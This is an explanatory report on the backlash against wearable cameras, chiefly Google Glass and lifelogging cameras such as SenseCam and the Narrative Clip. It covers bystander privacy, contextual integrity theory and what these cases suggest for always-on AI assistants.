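# What the backlash against wearable cameras suggests about always-on AI assistants that see and hear

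## Cameras in shared spaces: the devices, the people and the question

A wearable camera is worn on the body, for instance in a pair of glasses or on a lanyard, and can record whatever the wearer faces. Most current models also have a microphone and an internet connection, and many send their pictures and sound to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers the wearer's questions about them. People use these devices in shared spaces, meaning places such as streets, cafés, offices, homes and cars where they are among others who have not agreed to be recorded. People have argued over who may record whom in such places since hand-held cameras appeared in the 1880s, and the outcome has differed a good deal from device to device. AI assistants that process images and sound all day raise the same question again.

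### The parties

The wearer decides when to use the device. A bystander is anyone else whose face, voice or actions are recorded. The manufacturer designs and sells the device, often together with the app or AI service behind it. The operator of the place, such as a court, a school or a café owner, sets the rules there.

Most of the benefit goes to the wearer, who gets hands-free photographs, live translation, a record of the day and, for someone with poor peripheral vision, hazard warnings. Bystanders bear most of the risk. A phone or an ordinary camera gives them at least some warning. In CIVICUS Lens' *Smart glasses are covert recording devices* (2026), Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch explained that people who see a camera can ask its owner to stop, walk away, or behave as people do when they know they are being recorded. Camera glasses that look like ordinary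 glasses remove all of these options.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China, 232 of them current or potential wearers and 293 answering as bystanders, about six situations that differed in setting and in whether the people knew each other. Bystanders wanted more control over data sharing and more say before recording began than wearers were willing to grant. In sensitive settings, between 65 and 90 percent of bystanders said they would take some defensive step. The researchers attribute the gap to the structure of the situation rather than to ill will, and their follow-up interviews about twelve protective techniques support this explanation. Signals that bystanders notice also interrupt the conversation, and schemes that let bystanders refuse leave them to do the work of refusing. The survey answers are stated intentions about imagined situations,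 so they tell us little about how many people would actually speak up.

The same person can be a wearer at one time and a bystander at another. For *The connected gaze*, the sociologist Bruna (2026) interviewed users and non-users and found large differences in how well people master the glasses, which lead to differences in power between observer and observed. He also saw the two positions becoming more closely linked. For now, most people know only the bystander's position. In a January 2026 survey by CNIL, the French data protection authority, 87 percent of respondents had heard of smart glasses and 9 percent had ever had the chance to try a pair (*How do the French view smart glasses?*).

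Manufacturers sell to wearers, not bystanders, so it is unsurprising that they have moved towards designs indistinguishable from ordinary eyewear, a trend the G7 privacy regulators describe in CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026). Manufacturers may also want to use the recordings to improve their AI models. Meta's choices have a large effect because it holds about 76 percent of the world market, according to CIVICUS Lens. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, explains that the user, the maker or the provider of a linked app may each be responsible for a recording under EU law.

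Operators care about what their place is for. Courts need witnesses to speak freely, so courts in England and Wales now make visitors hand in Meta's glasses at the entrance, as Eunews reported. Operators can also refuse entry, which bystanders cannot do.

### From the Kodak to assistants that see

The Kodak, a box camera small enough to hold in the hand, came on the market in the late 1880s. In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, complained in *The Right to Privacy* that "instantaneous photographs" and newspapers had invaded private and domestic life. TIME's *From the Mouths of Babes* credits their article with a new doctrine in American law. When a portrait required a sitting, photographer and sitter had a contract, and contract law could stop misuse, but newer cameras could photograph people without one. In 1888 an English court had used contract law to bar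 a photographer from selling copies of a customer's portrait. During argument the judge asked what would happen if someone took the likeness "on the sly", and the customer's lawyer admitted that no contract would then exist. Warren and Brandeis had a recent example in the actress Marion Manola, who went to court in New York in June 1890 over a flash photograph of her on stage in tights. Her company's manager and a photographer had taken it from a theatre box without her consent. Warren and Brandeis proposed a right that holds against strangers too, and they extended it to any "modern device for recording or reproducing scenes or sounds".

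The right Warren and Brandeis proposed covers descriptions as well as copies, so a later device could not avoid it by turning a scene into words. They relied on *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), in which the court forbade even a catalogue describing private etchings by Queen Victoria and her husband. But the wrong they had in mind was publication. They thought the law would seldom compensate anyone for spoken gossip, because the harm was usually trifling, and they offered little protection against a person who takes a picture and keeps it private.

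From about 2000, camera phones put a camera in almost every pocket, though the owner still had to take the phone out and aim it. By then researchers were experimenting with lifelogging, the continuous automatic recording of one's own life for later recall. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) traces the development from early "memory prostheses" such as Forget-Me-Not to today's assistants. Dashcams spread in the 2010s. Google announced its Glass headset in April 2012, and by January 2019 it had effectively vanished from the consumer market, according to *Smart glasses and data protection* (2019) by the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Snap followed with cheaper camera glasses for younger buyers. In the early 2020s Meta and Ray-Ban released models that look like ordinary frames.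 According to the CNIL, today's versions include an assistant that switches on the camera or microphone when it needs them to answer a question. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes a prototype AI agent that runs on smart glasses without waiting for commands. Its developers tested it on themselves and left the privacy of bystanders as an open problem.

### Four ways of working

People use "always on" for devices that do very different things. The Future of Privacy Forum (2016), a think tank in Washington, found the phrase unhelpful and proposed three classes instead: devices that start at the press of a button, devices that start at a spoken phrase, and devices that run all the time. Bystanders have at least as much reason to care about what a device keeps as about what starts it, and sorting devices by both gives four types.

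Capture on command is the familiar mode. The camera records only when the user triggers it, as when a tourist presses a button on camera glasses to photograph a market stall. In loop recording, the camera runs continuously but overwrites its footage unless an event saves a clip. A dashcam, for example, soon overwrites footage of an uneventful drive but keeps the last few minutes if there is a crash.

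Continuous recording that is kept has no such built-in forgetting. A pendant might, for example, store the sound of a whole working day so that its owner can search it later. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026), which tests AI systems on this kind of material, notes that such logs inevitably contain the speech of colleagues, relatives and strangers. The study avoided this problem by using an already published dataset and simulated conversations, an option not open to someone wearing the pendant on a commuter train.

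In continuous analysis, the sensor also runs all the time, but the device keeps only text or conclusions. *WSCoach* (2025), for example, is a wearable that monitors its user's speech, plays a sound when they say an unwanted word, and deletes the raw audio at once. Three of the twelve people who tried it still worried that it might process something sensitive, and some felt watched. The sample is very small, but these users knew the audio was deleted, and a stranger at the next desk would have to trust that it was.

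"Always-on" covers loop recording, continuous recording that is kept, and continuous analysis, because in each the sensor runs without a fresh command. An always-on AI assistant normally does one of the last two. A smart speaker is a borderline case. Its microphone is live all day, but it records and transmits only after a trigger phrase, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding Uses of Audio Sensors in Connected Devices* (2017), preferred the term "always ready". For a bystander, this is effectively capture on command as long as the speaker works as advertised. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, pointed out that only software and company policy keep it that way, and Malkin, Egelman and Wagner, in *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*, expected assistants to replace the trigger phrase with continuous listening. The same pair of glasses could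 in principle switch between any of these four modes from one month to the next, with no outward sign of the change.

### Contextual integrity, and a conversation in a café

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory around the question of why any of this should bother someone sitting in public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) applied it to surveillance in public places, which older accounts of privacy handled badly, and *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) set it out step by step.

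On this view, privacy is the appropriate flow of information about people, not secrecy. Patients tell doctors about symptoms, for example, and tenants tell landlords about income. What counts as appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, meaning a kind of social activity with its own roles and purposes, such as health care or friendship, more than a physical place. To judge whether a practice respects those norms, one also has to specify five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what condition it passes from one party to the other. Nissenbaum calls this condition the "transmission principle". Consent is one example, and others are confidence, purchase, legal duty and reciprocity. If any of the five is missing, the description of the practice is ambiguous.

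Suppose Anna tells a friend in a café that she has started taking antidepressants and that Paul, her manager, is drinking again. A man at the next table overhears. Now suppose the man is wearing an assistant that transcribes the speech around him.

| | The neighbour overhears | The neighbour's assistant transcribes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Friends talking in a café | The same |
| Sender | Anna, a little too loudly | The neighbour's device |
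| Recipient | The friend and, by accident, the neighbour | Also the company running the assistant, and anyone who later gets into the account |
| Subject | Anna and Paul | The same |
| Type of information | The gist, as far as he remembers it | The exact words, with time and place |
| Condition of transfer | Anna can see him and lower her voice; manners require him not to repeat it | Anna has no notice; the text stays until someone deletes it |

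Anna's words are the same in both columns, and people usually defend the device by saying that the man could hear her anyway. Nissenbaum addressed the same defence of video cameras in public places. Anyone passing could already see the people being filmed, but those people could no longer see who was watching them, so reciprocity was lost. In the café, Anna loses that reciprocity too, her words are no longer forgotten, and they reach a recipient she has never heard of. Warren and Brandeis would be of limited use to her, since nobody has published anything.

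Breaking a norm does not by itself make a new practice wrong under Nissenbaum's theory, which would otherwise condemn every novelty. She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, then compares the old and new practices on three counts: the interests of those affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The neighbour may be hard of hearing and need captions to follow his own companion. Paul has interests too, although he is not in the room. On purposes, Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear leaks will lie to their doctors or stay away. A café similarly loses some of its point when people watch their words, though much less is at stake. Captions that vanish after a few seconds would probably pass this test, but a searchable archive would be much harder to justify.

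Designers can therefore change single items instead of choosing between recording and not recording. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Basu and Ranganathan, 2026) proposes an always-listening assistant that checks each voice and captures only its owner's. In the café it would keep nothing Anna said. It would also miss the other side of its owner's conversations, so the system requests the missing context from other people's assistants, under rules that depend on how the people know each other. This helps only if the other person has an assistant too. Anna would also have no way to know which kind of assistant was beside her.

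Inference is harder to deal with. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Each remark is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the guest confessed to murder. A person would hear both only by luck, whereas an assistant that keeps months of transcripts will have many such pairs on file, and the norms that governed each remark may not cover the conclusion.

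Nissenbaum's theory has weak points, some of which she admits. Existing norms may simply reflect what suited the powerful. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add how the information is used to the theory's list of items, and she has come close to agreeing. Wang and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for camera glasses, which is that nobody has yet settled the conditions of transfer for capture that goes on everywhere. Leaving the judgement to the assistant does not appear to solve the problem either. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that remembers conversations, cites tests in which language models reasoned poorly about such norms even when they could recite privacy policies.

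### The question

Some of the devices in this history became ordinary and others did not. Which factors predicted whether people accepted or refused a device, and do they also apply to assistants and robots that perceive their surroundings all the time? The likely factors are the signal that bystanders get, the purpose of the recording, the place, what happens to the footage later, whether the device can identify people by their faces, and the law.

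Wearers, operators and bystanders show acceptance in different ways. Sales figures show whether wearers accept a device, and house rules show whether operators do. Bystanders buy nothing and seldom own the premises, so their acceptance has to be judged from surveys, complaints, quarrels and, after a while, legislation. A product can sell by the million and still be unwelcome to the people around its wearers. The devices also differ in several features at once. A dashcam is in a car, points at the road and records over its old footage, and its history alone cannot show which of these features affected its acceptance.

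## How people around the wearer rejected Google Glass

Google Glass was a headset shaped like a glasses frame, with a small prism above the right eye that served as a screen. It had a camera, a microphone and an internet connection, usually through the wearer's phone. The camera ran only when the wearer pressed a button or spoke a command, but many people who objected to Glass believed that it was, or might be, filming all the time. Much of the trouble it caused came from that uncertainty.

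Google announced Glass in April 2012. That June, at its developer conference in San Francisco, four skydivers wearing the glasses jumped from an airship and landed on the roof of the conference centre as the audience watched live through the headsets' cameras. Developers in the hall could order a prototype for $1,500. In early 2013 Google ran a social media contest to choose 8,000 more buyers, whom it called Explorers, and it delivered the first headsets that April. Anyone in the United States could buy one on a single day in April 2014 and again from mid-May, and British sales began in June at £1,000. On 15 January 2015 Google announced the end of the Explorer programme and stopped selling the headset to the public. A workplace version, the Enterprise Edition, became widely available to companies in July 2017, after trials in the factories of firms such as Boeing and GE. Google released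 a second version in 2019 and stopped selling it in March 2023.

### What bystanders could see

Google designed Glass to signal when its camera was in use. To take a picture, the wearer had to press a button on the frame or speak a command, and the small screen then lit up where other people could see it. Google (2013) described these features to privacy regulators and added that it prohibited outside developers from switching off the display while the camera was in use. But the screen also lit up when the wearer scrolled through messages, so other people could not tell from the light alone whether Glass was filming. One app, Winky, let the wearer take a photograph by winking, without pressing a button or speaking.

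Bystanders also had to know about the signal. When Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014) interviewed café customers for *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, a dance student who had heard of Glass, but not that it could film, asked, "Does it blink?" A philosophy student said he would be surprised if such cameras were not always on. Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) wrote that the shape of always-on body-worn cameras makes it hard for people nearby to tell whether they are in the frame.

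In 2014, a woman with children on a London station platform sternly asked a person wearing Glass whether it was filming. The headset was not filming. The wearer was testing it for the market research firm GfK (2014), which wondered whether she would have asked the same question of someone holding a phone at arm's length.

On 18 January 2014, the AMC cinema chain contacted the authorities about a man wearing Glass during a thriller at its cinema in Columbus, Ohio. Federal agents who investigate film piracy questioned him. They took no action after he confirmed that the headset held his prescription lenses and that the recording function was off, according to CBS News' *Ohio man questioned over Google Glass in theater*. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade body, had staff on site. It told Techdirt that it had seen no proof that Glass was a significant piracy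 threat (*MPAA & ICE Confirm They Interrogated A Guy For Wearing Google Glass*, 2014).

The best-known quarrel happened a month later at Molotov's, a San Francisco bar where the technology writer Sarah Slocum was wearing her headset. Other customers were at first curious and asked for demonstrations, as Wells (2014) reported in *Google Glass-wearing writer claims attack at San Francisco bar*. Later that night, a group got angry because they thought she was recording them. A friend of hers reportedly threw a punch, and a man pulled the headset off her face and ran. She chased him and got it back, but her purse was gone when she returned.

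Accounts differ on whether the camera was running, and the people who confronted Slocum had no way to check. A police spokesman, in ABC News' *Google Glass Snatched Right Off a User's Face* (2014), said only that three people had believed it was. Slocum wrote that she switched it on after someone verbally accosted her, and that the group came after her when she told them she was recording, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google Glass-wearing woman posts video of alleged S.F. bar attack* (2014). One witness thought that people felt insulted at being recorded "the entire time they're in public". The clip she posted lasted ten seconds. If her account is right, the suspicion came before the recording and helped cause it.

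### "Glasshole"

GfK noted that the word "Glasshole" began as a joke about inconsiderate users, but by August 2014 people increasingly applied it to anyone who owned the headset. As a result, even wearers who had never filmed a stranger could no longer avoid the label by behaving well.

Google had tried to prevent such conflicts by publishing a list of dos and don'ts for Explorers on 18 February 2014, a few days before the fight at Molotov's. AFP's *Google asks Internet eyewear fans not to be "Glassholes"* (2014) linked the advice to incidents in which restaurants and pubs had thrown wearers out. Google told Explorers to ask permission before taking photos or videos of others, to turn Glass off wherever they would have to turn off a phone, and to answer questions patiently, if possible with a quick demonstration. Throughout the list, it compared the headset's camera to a phone's. The cameras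 could do similar things, but bystanders could see that a phone in a pocket wasn't filming and couldn't be sure about a headset on a face. Nothing on the list made it easier for them to tell what the device was doing.

Some of the resentment had little to do with cameras. Google also warned Explorers not to "Glass-out", meaning to stare into the prism for long periods, because they would look weird to the people around them. *The social construction of a Glasshole* (Due, 2015) examines how people used Glass while talking to others, dividing their attention between the screen and the conversation.

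Later devices have had the same problem. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a field study in which people controlled a device with a discreet ring. The finger movement was tiny, yet users reported feeling mentally detached from the conversation. In another study it covers, bystanders found it harder to tell that someone was working when the person wore a headset than when they used a laptop. Someone who called a wearer a Glasshole might therefore have been complaining about filming, inattention or both.

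### Bars, casinos and cinemas

The first ban came in March 2013, before any Explorer had a headset, when Dave Meinert announced that he would not allow Glass in his Seattle dive bar, the 5 Point. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he told a local radio station people went there to "be not known" and did not want anyone secretly filming them and posting the video online. He also admitted that the ban was partly a joke to get a reaction on Facebook. The bar already stopped customers from taking unwanted pictures of each other, so the ban extended that rule to Glass. After the video from Molotov's, more bars and restaurants in San Francisco turned wearers away, according to ABC7 News' *Backlash grows over people wearing Google Glass*.

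In June 2013 New Jersey's gaming regulator ordered the 12 casinos in Atlantic City to bar Google Glass because a poker player could use it to broadcast a hand to an accomplice (Parry, 2013, *Casinos ban gamblers from using Google Glass*). Caesars, which runs casinos in Las Vegas and elsewhere, told the local paper that gaming rules already prohibited computers and recording devices at the tables (*Las Vegas casinos, others ban gamblers from using Google Glass*).

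Cinemas worried that people would use Google Glass to pirate films. Within a week of the British launch in June 2014, the Cinema Exhibitors' Association advised its members to keep Glass out, and the Vue chain banned it. The association could only make recommendations (GBH, 2014). Its policy covered the whole auditorium whether or not a film was playing, and it gave customer privacy as a reason alongside film theft, according to Cineuropa's *UK cinemas ban Google Glass*. Google replied that a headset worn above the eyes, with a screen that lights up whenever it is active, was a poor tool for secret filming.

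In October 2014 the MPAA, which had seen no significant threat in January, joined the American cinema owners' association in recommending zero tolerance. *US theaters advised to ban 'smart' watches and glasses* (2014) describes the resulting voluntary guidelines, which told customers to turn wearable devices off and put them away at show time. This is easy for someone with a phone, but the man in Columbus would have had to watch the film without his glasses.

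Only the bars banned Glass mainly to protect other customers, though people often cite all these bans as proof of a revolt over privacy. The casinos were protecting their games, and the cinemas were chiefly protecting films. Whatever the reason, each ban added to the number of places where wearers had to take off their expensive glasses.

### What café customers said

Newspapers report fights but seldom uneventful evenings, so the incidents are weak evidence of how most people felt. To study ordinary reactions, Denning and colleagues held 12 sessions in eight Seattle cafés in the spring and summer of 2013. One researcher sat down to work wearing video glasses with a dummy camera attached, while another, already seated, watched the room and later approached customers for an interview. They spoke to 31 people in 23 interviews, and only four others refused.

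Eleven of the 31 had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers had favoured people who seemed to have seen them. Sixteen were indifferent to the idea of being near such a device, 12 were negative and one was positive, and six expressed more than one kind of feeling. Several of the indifferent people reasoned that security cameras and phones were already filming them everywhere. Ten thought that recording with glasses was similar to recording with a phone, while eight thought that glasses were different.

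Sixteen people in the study mentioned how subtle the glasses were, five how easily a wearer could start recording, and eight how rare the devices were, which meant nobody would expect them. If the glasses became common, people would learn to expect them, as one man predicted. But manufacturers make glasses popular partly by making them look ordinary, which also makes recording harder to notice.

People's objections depended on the circumstances. They named bathrooms, bedrooms, locker rooms and other people's homes as places where nobody should record. They minded more if they were doing something embarrassing, or if the wearer might post the result online. One man said he would look the wearer over and worry only if the wearer looked "like a pervert". Others thought about who might recognise the people recorded. A foster mother feared for the children in her care, and a social worker feared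 that violent former partners could trace the people who had fled them.

Seventeen of the 31 people wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, seven did not want this or did not care, and the other answers were unclear or missing. Many of the seventeen added conditions, such as being asked only if they were the focus of the recording, and some doubted that asking everyone was practical. Twelve were interested in a device that would block others from recording them, and six were not.

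The researchers treated their counts as rough, with good reason. Seattle is full of technology companies, the team left out people who were deep in work or conversation, and the dummy camera didn't record anyone in the cafés. But GfK's much looser test had a similar result. Its nine testers wore a real headset in London and Paris for a few days each and met more curiosity than hostility. Although the average reaction was mild, a café with 20 customers would contain seven or eight who disliked the device if the Seattle proportions held, and any one of them could start an argument.

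### The regulators' letter

Customers in bars and cafés mostly worried about the person wearing the headset, while data protection authorities worried about Google. In a joint letter to Google's chief executive, Larry Page, published on 18 June 2013, Canada's privacy commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, and 36 provincial and foreign counterparts, including the EU's national regulators, complained that Google had not approached most of them and that what they knew about Glass came largely from press reports and Google's publicity (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2013).

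The regulators asked Google eight questions. Four were about data: how Glass complied with data protection laws, what safeguards Google and app developers had in place, what information Google collected and shared with others, and how it meant to use that information. They also asked how Google would handle face recognition in future, and whether it was doing anything about wider problems such as the covert collection of information about other people. The last two questions were whether Google had done a privacy risk assessment whose results it would share, and whether it would let the regulators test the device.

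Google's reply, dated 27 June and signed by its global privacy counsel, Peter Fleischer, dealt mostly with the wearer's controls. He described the button, the voice commands, the lit screen and the ways to delete content or wipe a lost headset, and he said Google would not approve face-recognition apps for the time being. He did not explain what Google itself collected through Glass or what it would do with the data, and he did not offer a risk assessment or a demonstration. He was relaxed about house rules, noting that some places might take their own measures, as they did with phones and cameras, and the bars, casinos and cinemas did so.

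### Did privacy end it?

People usually blame the failure of Glass on the public's fear of secret filming. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) concludes that bad public perception was itself the barrier, and that the weakness behind the privacy concerns did not really exist because Glass had no depth sensors, a camera of limited resolution and little computing power. This underrates the complaint. People at Molotov's were worried about being filmed, and the camera could film anyone in front of the wearer in high-definition video. The paper also lists cost and harassment in public beside privacy among the concerns about Glass, which leaves open how much each contributed.

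Glass had other faults, any of which might have limited sales even if no bystander had objected. It cost $1,500. Owners reported that it could record only 30 to 45 minutes of video before the battery ran out, according to UKTN's *UK cinemas have already banned Google Glass* (2014). Early owners complained of bugs, and Digital Trends judged that Glass could do "only a fraction" of what a smartphone could, on a screen with room for little more than a single tweet. Some people thought Glass could record all day, which its battery made impossible, but few strangers would have known that.

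Reactions to how Glass looked are harder to separate from reactions to its camera. All nine of GfK's testers were uneasy about wearing Glass in public because it was conspicuously expensive, they doubted they could carry off the design, and they feared hostility. The Washington Post's *My Awkward Week with Google Glass* (2014) describes strangers staring and whispering, which the reporter hated. A wearer cannot easily tell whether people are staring because of the camera, the strange frame or the price. Price may have added to the hostility too, since one witness at Molotov's remarked that a bar with a "punk rock" crowd was not the place for Google Glass. Design may also affect how people judge the wearer. In an experiment cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, people judged health workers from photographs, and the design of the glasses changed how warm and competent the workers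 seemed.

There is some evidence that bystanders made Glass unpleasant to wear. One of GfK's testers took the headset off at a paddling pool because he feared what other parents would think, and none of them wore it into a public toilet. The pressure continued after Glass. *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, a study in which 15 people kept diaries about camera glasses, found that wearers thought the privacy indicators were ineffective and felt emotionally burdened with protecting the people around them. Concern about privacy therefore probably reduced how much people used Glass and how willing they were to be seen in it. It is not known how many sales were lost as a result. Finding out would take something like a survey of people who considered buying Glass and decided against it, or a comparison of sales of the same headset with and without a camera.

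Later products only partly clarify why people rejected Glass. Meta's camera glasses have found the consumer market that Glass never reached, so a camera on the face is not enough to make a product fail. But they also look like ordinary frames, so wearers aren't embarrassed and the people around them aren't warned about the camera.

The Enterprise Edition kept the camera and the prism and sold for almost six years, more than twice as long as the Explorer version. In a factory, the employer pays for the headset, it has a definite job, and the people nearby are colleagues who follow the same rules. These differences are consistent with the idea that place and purpose matter to bystanders, but they also remove the problems of price and lack of uses, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. Google ended the workplace version in 2023, which shows that a Glass headset could fail commercially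 even though strangers in bars hardly ever encountered it.

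## Lifelogging: recording everything in order to remember it

Small companies sold lifelogging cameras to the public in the same years as Google Glass, and these cameras came much closer than Glass to filming all the time. The wearer clips the camera on in the morning, and it takes pictures automatically until the evening, which researchers call passive capture. The wearer can later look up a face, a place or a forgotten afternoon.

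### From WearCam to the Narrative Clip

Early wearable cameras relied on the wearer to decide when to film. WearCam, a head-mounted video camera by the engineer Steve Mann, let its user start filming when something interesting happened. *SenseCam* (Hodges, Williams and colleagues, 2006) describes later prototypes that automated this decision. StartleCam, from 1998, measured the electrical conductivity of the wearer's skin, which changes with excitement, and started filming when it detected certain patterns. Hewlett-Packard's Casual Capture filmed continuously, and software picked out the interesting parts afterwards.

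The SenseCam, which Microsoft Research announced in 2003, is a camera that hangs from a lanyard. It has no viewfinder because nobody aims it, and its fish-eye lens captures nearly everything in front of the wearer. It takes a picture when the light, temperature or sound level changes markedly, or when the wearer is still and a heat sensor detects movement nearby. If none of this happens for about 30 seconds, a timer triggers one.

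Its designers decided against photographing as fast as possible and sorting the pictures later. At the top speed of about one picture every five seconds, the battery lasted just under 12 hours instead of nearly 24. Hodges and his colleagues also felt that a device that captured images continuously would worry people more than one that took a snapshot every half minute.

Elsewhere at Microsoft, Jim Gemmell and Gordon Bell worked on MyLifeBits, an attempt to keep a person's whole life in digital form. In 2004 they published a paper with Lyndsay Williams of the SenseCam team on passive capture for a "personal lifetime store". A camera like SenseCam could record the parts of a day that leave no e-mail or document.

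Two consumer products followed. The British company OMG, which had already used the SenseCam technology in the Revue, a camera for medical researchers, launched the Autographer in September 2012 at £399, according to OMG plc's *Autographer is the world's first intelligent, wearable camera* (2012). The Autographer took up to 2,000 photos a day, triggered by changes in light, colour, motion, direction and location (Dezeen's *Autographer camera by OMG Life with Chauhan Studio* describes the design). The Narrative Clip, from Sweden, was a 36-millimetre plastic square that weighed 20 grams. Narrative advertised it with the line "You won't even notice it's there". It took two pictures a minute, and the wearer put it face down to stop it.

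Two pictures a minute add up to 1,920 over a 16-hour waking day. The Clip's memory of 8,000 pictures would fill up in a little over four days, and a year of daily wear would produce about 700,000. Microsoft's viewing software for the SenseCam could play ten pictures a second, so a day's pictures would take just over three minutes to view. But a wearer who spent only two seconds deciding whether to keep, delete or share each picture would need more than an hour every evening. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data*, a review of the research, identifies processing such quantities as the main challenge for visual lifelogs.

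### Pictures as a memory aid

The best evidence that such pictures are useful comes from people with memory loss. Hodges and colleagues tested the SenseCam with Mrs B, a 63-year-old woman. Brain inflammation had damaged her hippocampus, which memory depends on, and she normally remembered nothing of an event after a week. She wore the camera to nine events that she wanted to remember, and her husband wrote down the key points of each one. The next day he asked what she recalled, noted her answers for scoring against his list, and then went through the pictures with her. They repeated this every two days for at least two weeks.

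Over that time her recall nearly tripled. The couple then stopped looking at the pictures for a month, and later for two and three months, viewing them again before each gap. At the final test she remembered an average of 76 percent of the key points, although some of the events had happened as much as 11 months earlier. For comparison, Mr B kept a detailed written diary of three other events. She remembered these while the couple kept reading the diary together, but after a month without it she had forgotten them completely. Mrs B also recalled things that no photograph could show, such as food that had not tasted nice, which suggests that the pictures revived her own memories.

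The trial had one patient, and her husband chose the key points, asked the questions and knew which events the camera had recorded. A brain-imaging study by Berry, Hampshire and colleagues, *The neural basis of effective memory therapy*, also found that SenseCam helped, but it is not independent, because five of its authors had also worked on the trial with Mrs B. Microsoft funded both. In the imaging study, a woman whose amnesia came from the same kind of brain inflammation as Mrs B's reviewed one event in SenseCam pictures and another in a diary, equally often. Weeks later she remembered the photographed event much better, and her memory of the other was no better than chance. Recognising the SenseCam pictures activated brain regions associated with normal memory for events.

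In *A Critical Review of the Effects of Wearable Cameras on Memory*, Silva, Pinho and colleagues (2016) found 25 studies, 11 of them case studies, and concluded that reviewing the pictures clearly helped both recall and recognition. The effect in healthy people could be modest. In a study of 19 undergraduates, looking at ten of their own pictures helped them remember about two more events from the day. In another experiment, the camera did not help people recognise unusual actions from a walk. Reviewing pictures could also create false memories. Visitors who reviewed pictures of a museum tour became more likely to "recognise" related pictures from parts they had never seen. One patient, who had learned from his pictures that he had visited a building with striking columns, came to believe that he had been to any place with such columns.

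*Autobiographical Memory Training for Older Adults using Wearable Cameras* (Felinto and Gauer, 2025) reviewed nine studies. It found this training more effective for healthy people and those in the early stages of dementia than for patients in advanced stages, and judged it unlikely to reverse symptoms. A 55-year-old patient with mild impairment remembered 68 percent of the details of photographed events after two weeks, compared with 30 percent with a diary. In a larger experiment, 46 healthy older adults toured a park, and those with a wearable camera later recalled more than those who took their own photographs. But the wearable cameras took between 126 and 293 pictures each, while the visitors taking their own took fewer than 40, so the number of reminders may explain the difference. Controlled trials are scarce. *Usefulness of Wearable Cameras as a Tool to Enhance Chronic Disease Self-Management*,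 a review of the wider medical use of these cameras, found only one randomised trial, with 16 people.

None of the 25 studies in the review by Silva and colleagues used an Autographer or a Narrative Clip. The patients who benefited most went through pictures of a few chosen events with a partner or a researcher every other day. A healthy person with 1,920 new photographs each evening is unlikely to review them this way.

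### Thirty-six students with cameras

In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) studied how ordinary people use a camera that runs by itself. They gave 36 undergraduates at Indiana University a phone to wear on a bright red lanyard from Monday to Friday. An app took a picture every five minutes between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., and a sticker alerted people nearby. The students could pause the camera for up to an hour or delete the last 15, 30 or 60 minutes of pictures on the spot. In the evening they reviewed the day's pictures on a website, deleted any they didn't want to keep, and marked which they would be uncomfortable sharing with friends, acquaintances or everyone. The analysis covered 14,744 pictures from Tuesday to Thursday, about 410 per student.

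Most students protected their privacy by pausing the camera. They did this about twice a day on average, mainly because they were using the bathroom or were somewhere that prohibited recording. About 5 percent of the pauses were to avoid photographing someone nearby, and another 5 percent were because someone was undressed. Only seven of the 36 students ever used the button that deleted the last few minutes.

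Students deleted 476 pictures during the evening review, 214 of them from one student, while sixteen students deleted nothing. They gave no reason for deleting 282 of the pictures and discarded another 158 as unusable. Of the remaining 36, they deleted ten because of a computer screen and ten because of the people in them.

Hoyle and colleagues concluded that lifeloggers care about the privacy of bystanders. The students' opinions partly support this. Of the students, 61 percent agreed that wearers should have people's consent in non-public places, and 40 percent thought so even in public. Two asked the other members of their sorority houses for permission. Their choices about the pictures are weaker evidence, because they were willing to share 92 percent of them with everyone, and it made no difference whether a picture showed other people. A visible computer screen lowered the rate from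 95 to 87 percent. The students may already have kept out the worst pictures of other people by pausing the recording, but with the pictures that remained, they were more careful about showing their screens than about showing other people.

The researchers were surprised by how little trouble the cameras caused, given the press coverage of Glass. No student reported a conflict, 26 reported positive interest, and 24 said that nobody had asked them to stop recording. One student's roommate avoided them all week, and a professor held a class vote on the camera, which the class chose to allow.

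This study was a mild test of what the public would tolerate. The camera took a tenth as many pictures as a Narrative Clip, it had a label, and the university forbade the students to wear it in places such as locker rooms, or in dormitory rooms unless the others present agreed. The researchers asked the wearers, not the bystanders, how bystanders had reacted. They noted that people relaxed once they understood how the device worked, for example that it did not record speech.

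### Why the products failed

Narrative, then called Memoto, asked for $50,000 on Kickstarter in October 2012 and raised $550,189 from 2,871 people within 36 days, according to its published history. In September 2016 it told customers it was closing. Engadget's *Narrative shuts down its lifelogging camera business* (2016) attributes the closure to financial trouble that a restructuring that summer had failed to fix, and adds that few people seemed to have embraced the idea. PetaPixel's *Lifelogging Camera Maker Narrative is Going Out of Business* (2016) quotes Ben Wood, who had loved this type of camera but said "it became clear through use it was not viable".

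OMG's consumer division had already stopped making the Autographer. Its managing director told Wareable that solving the technical problems while building a market had stretched the company's resources.

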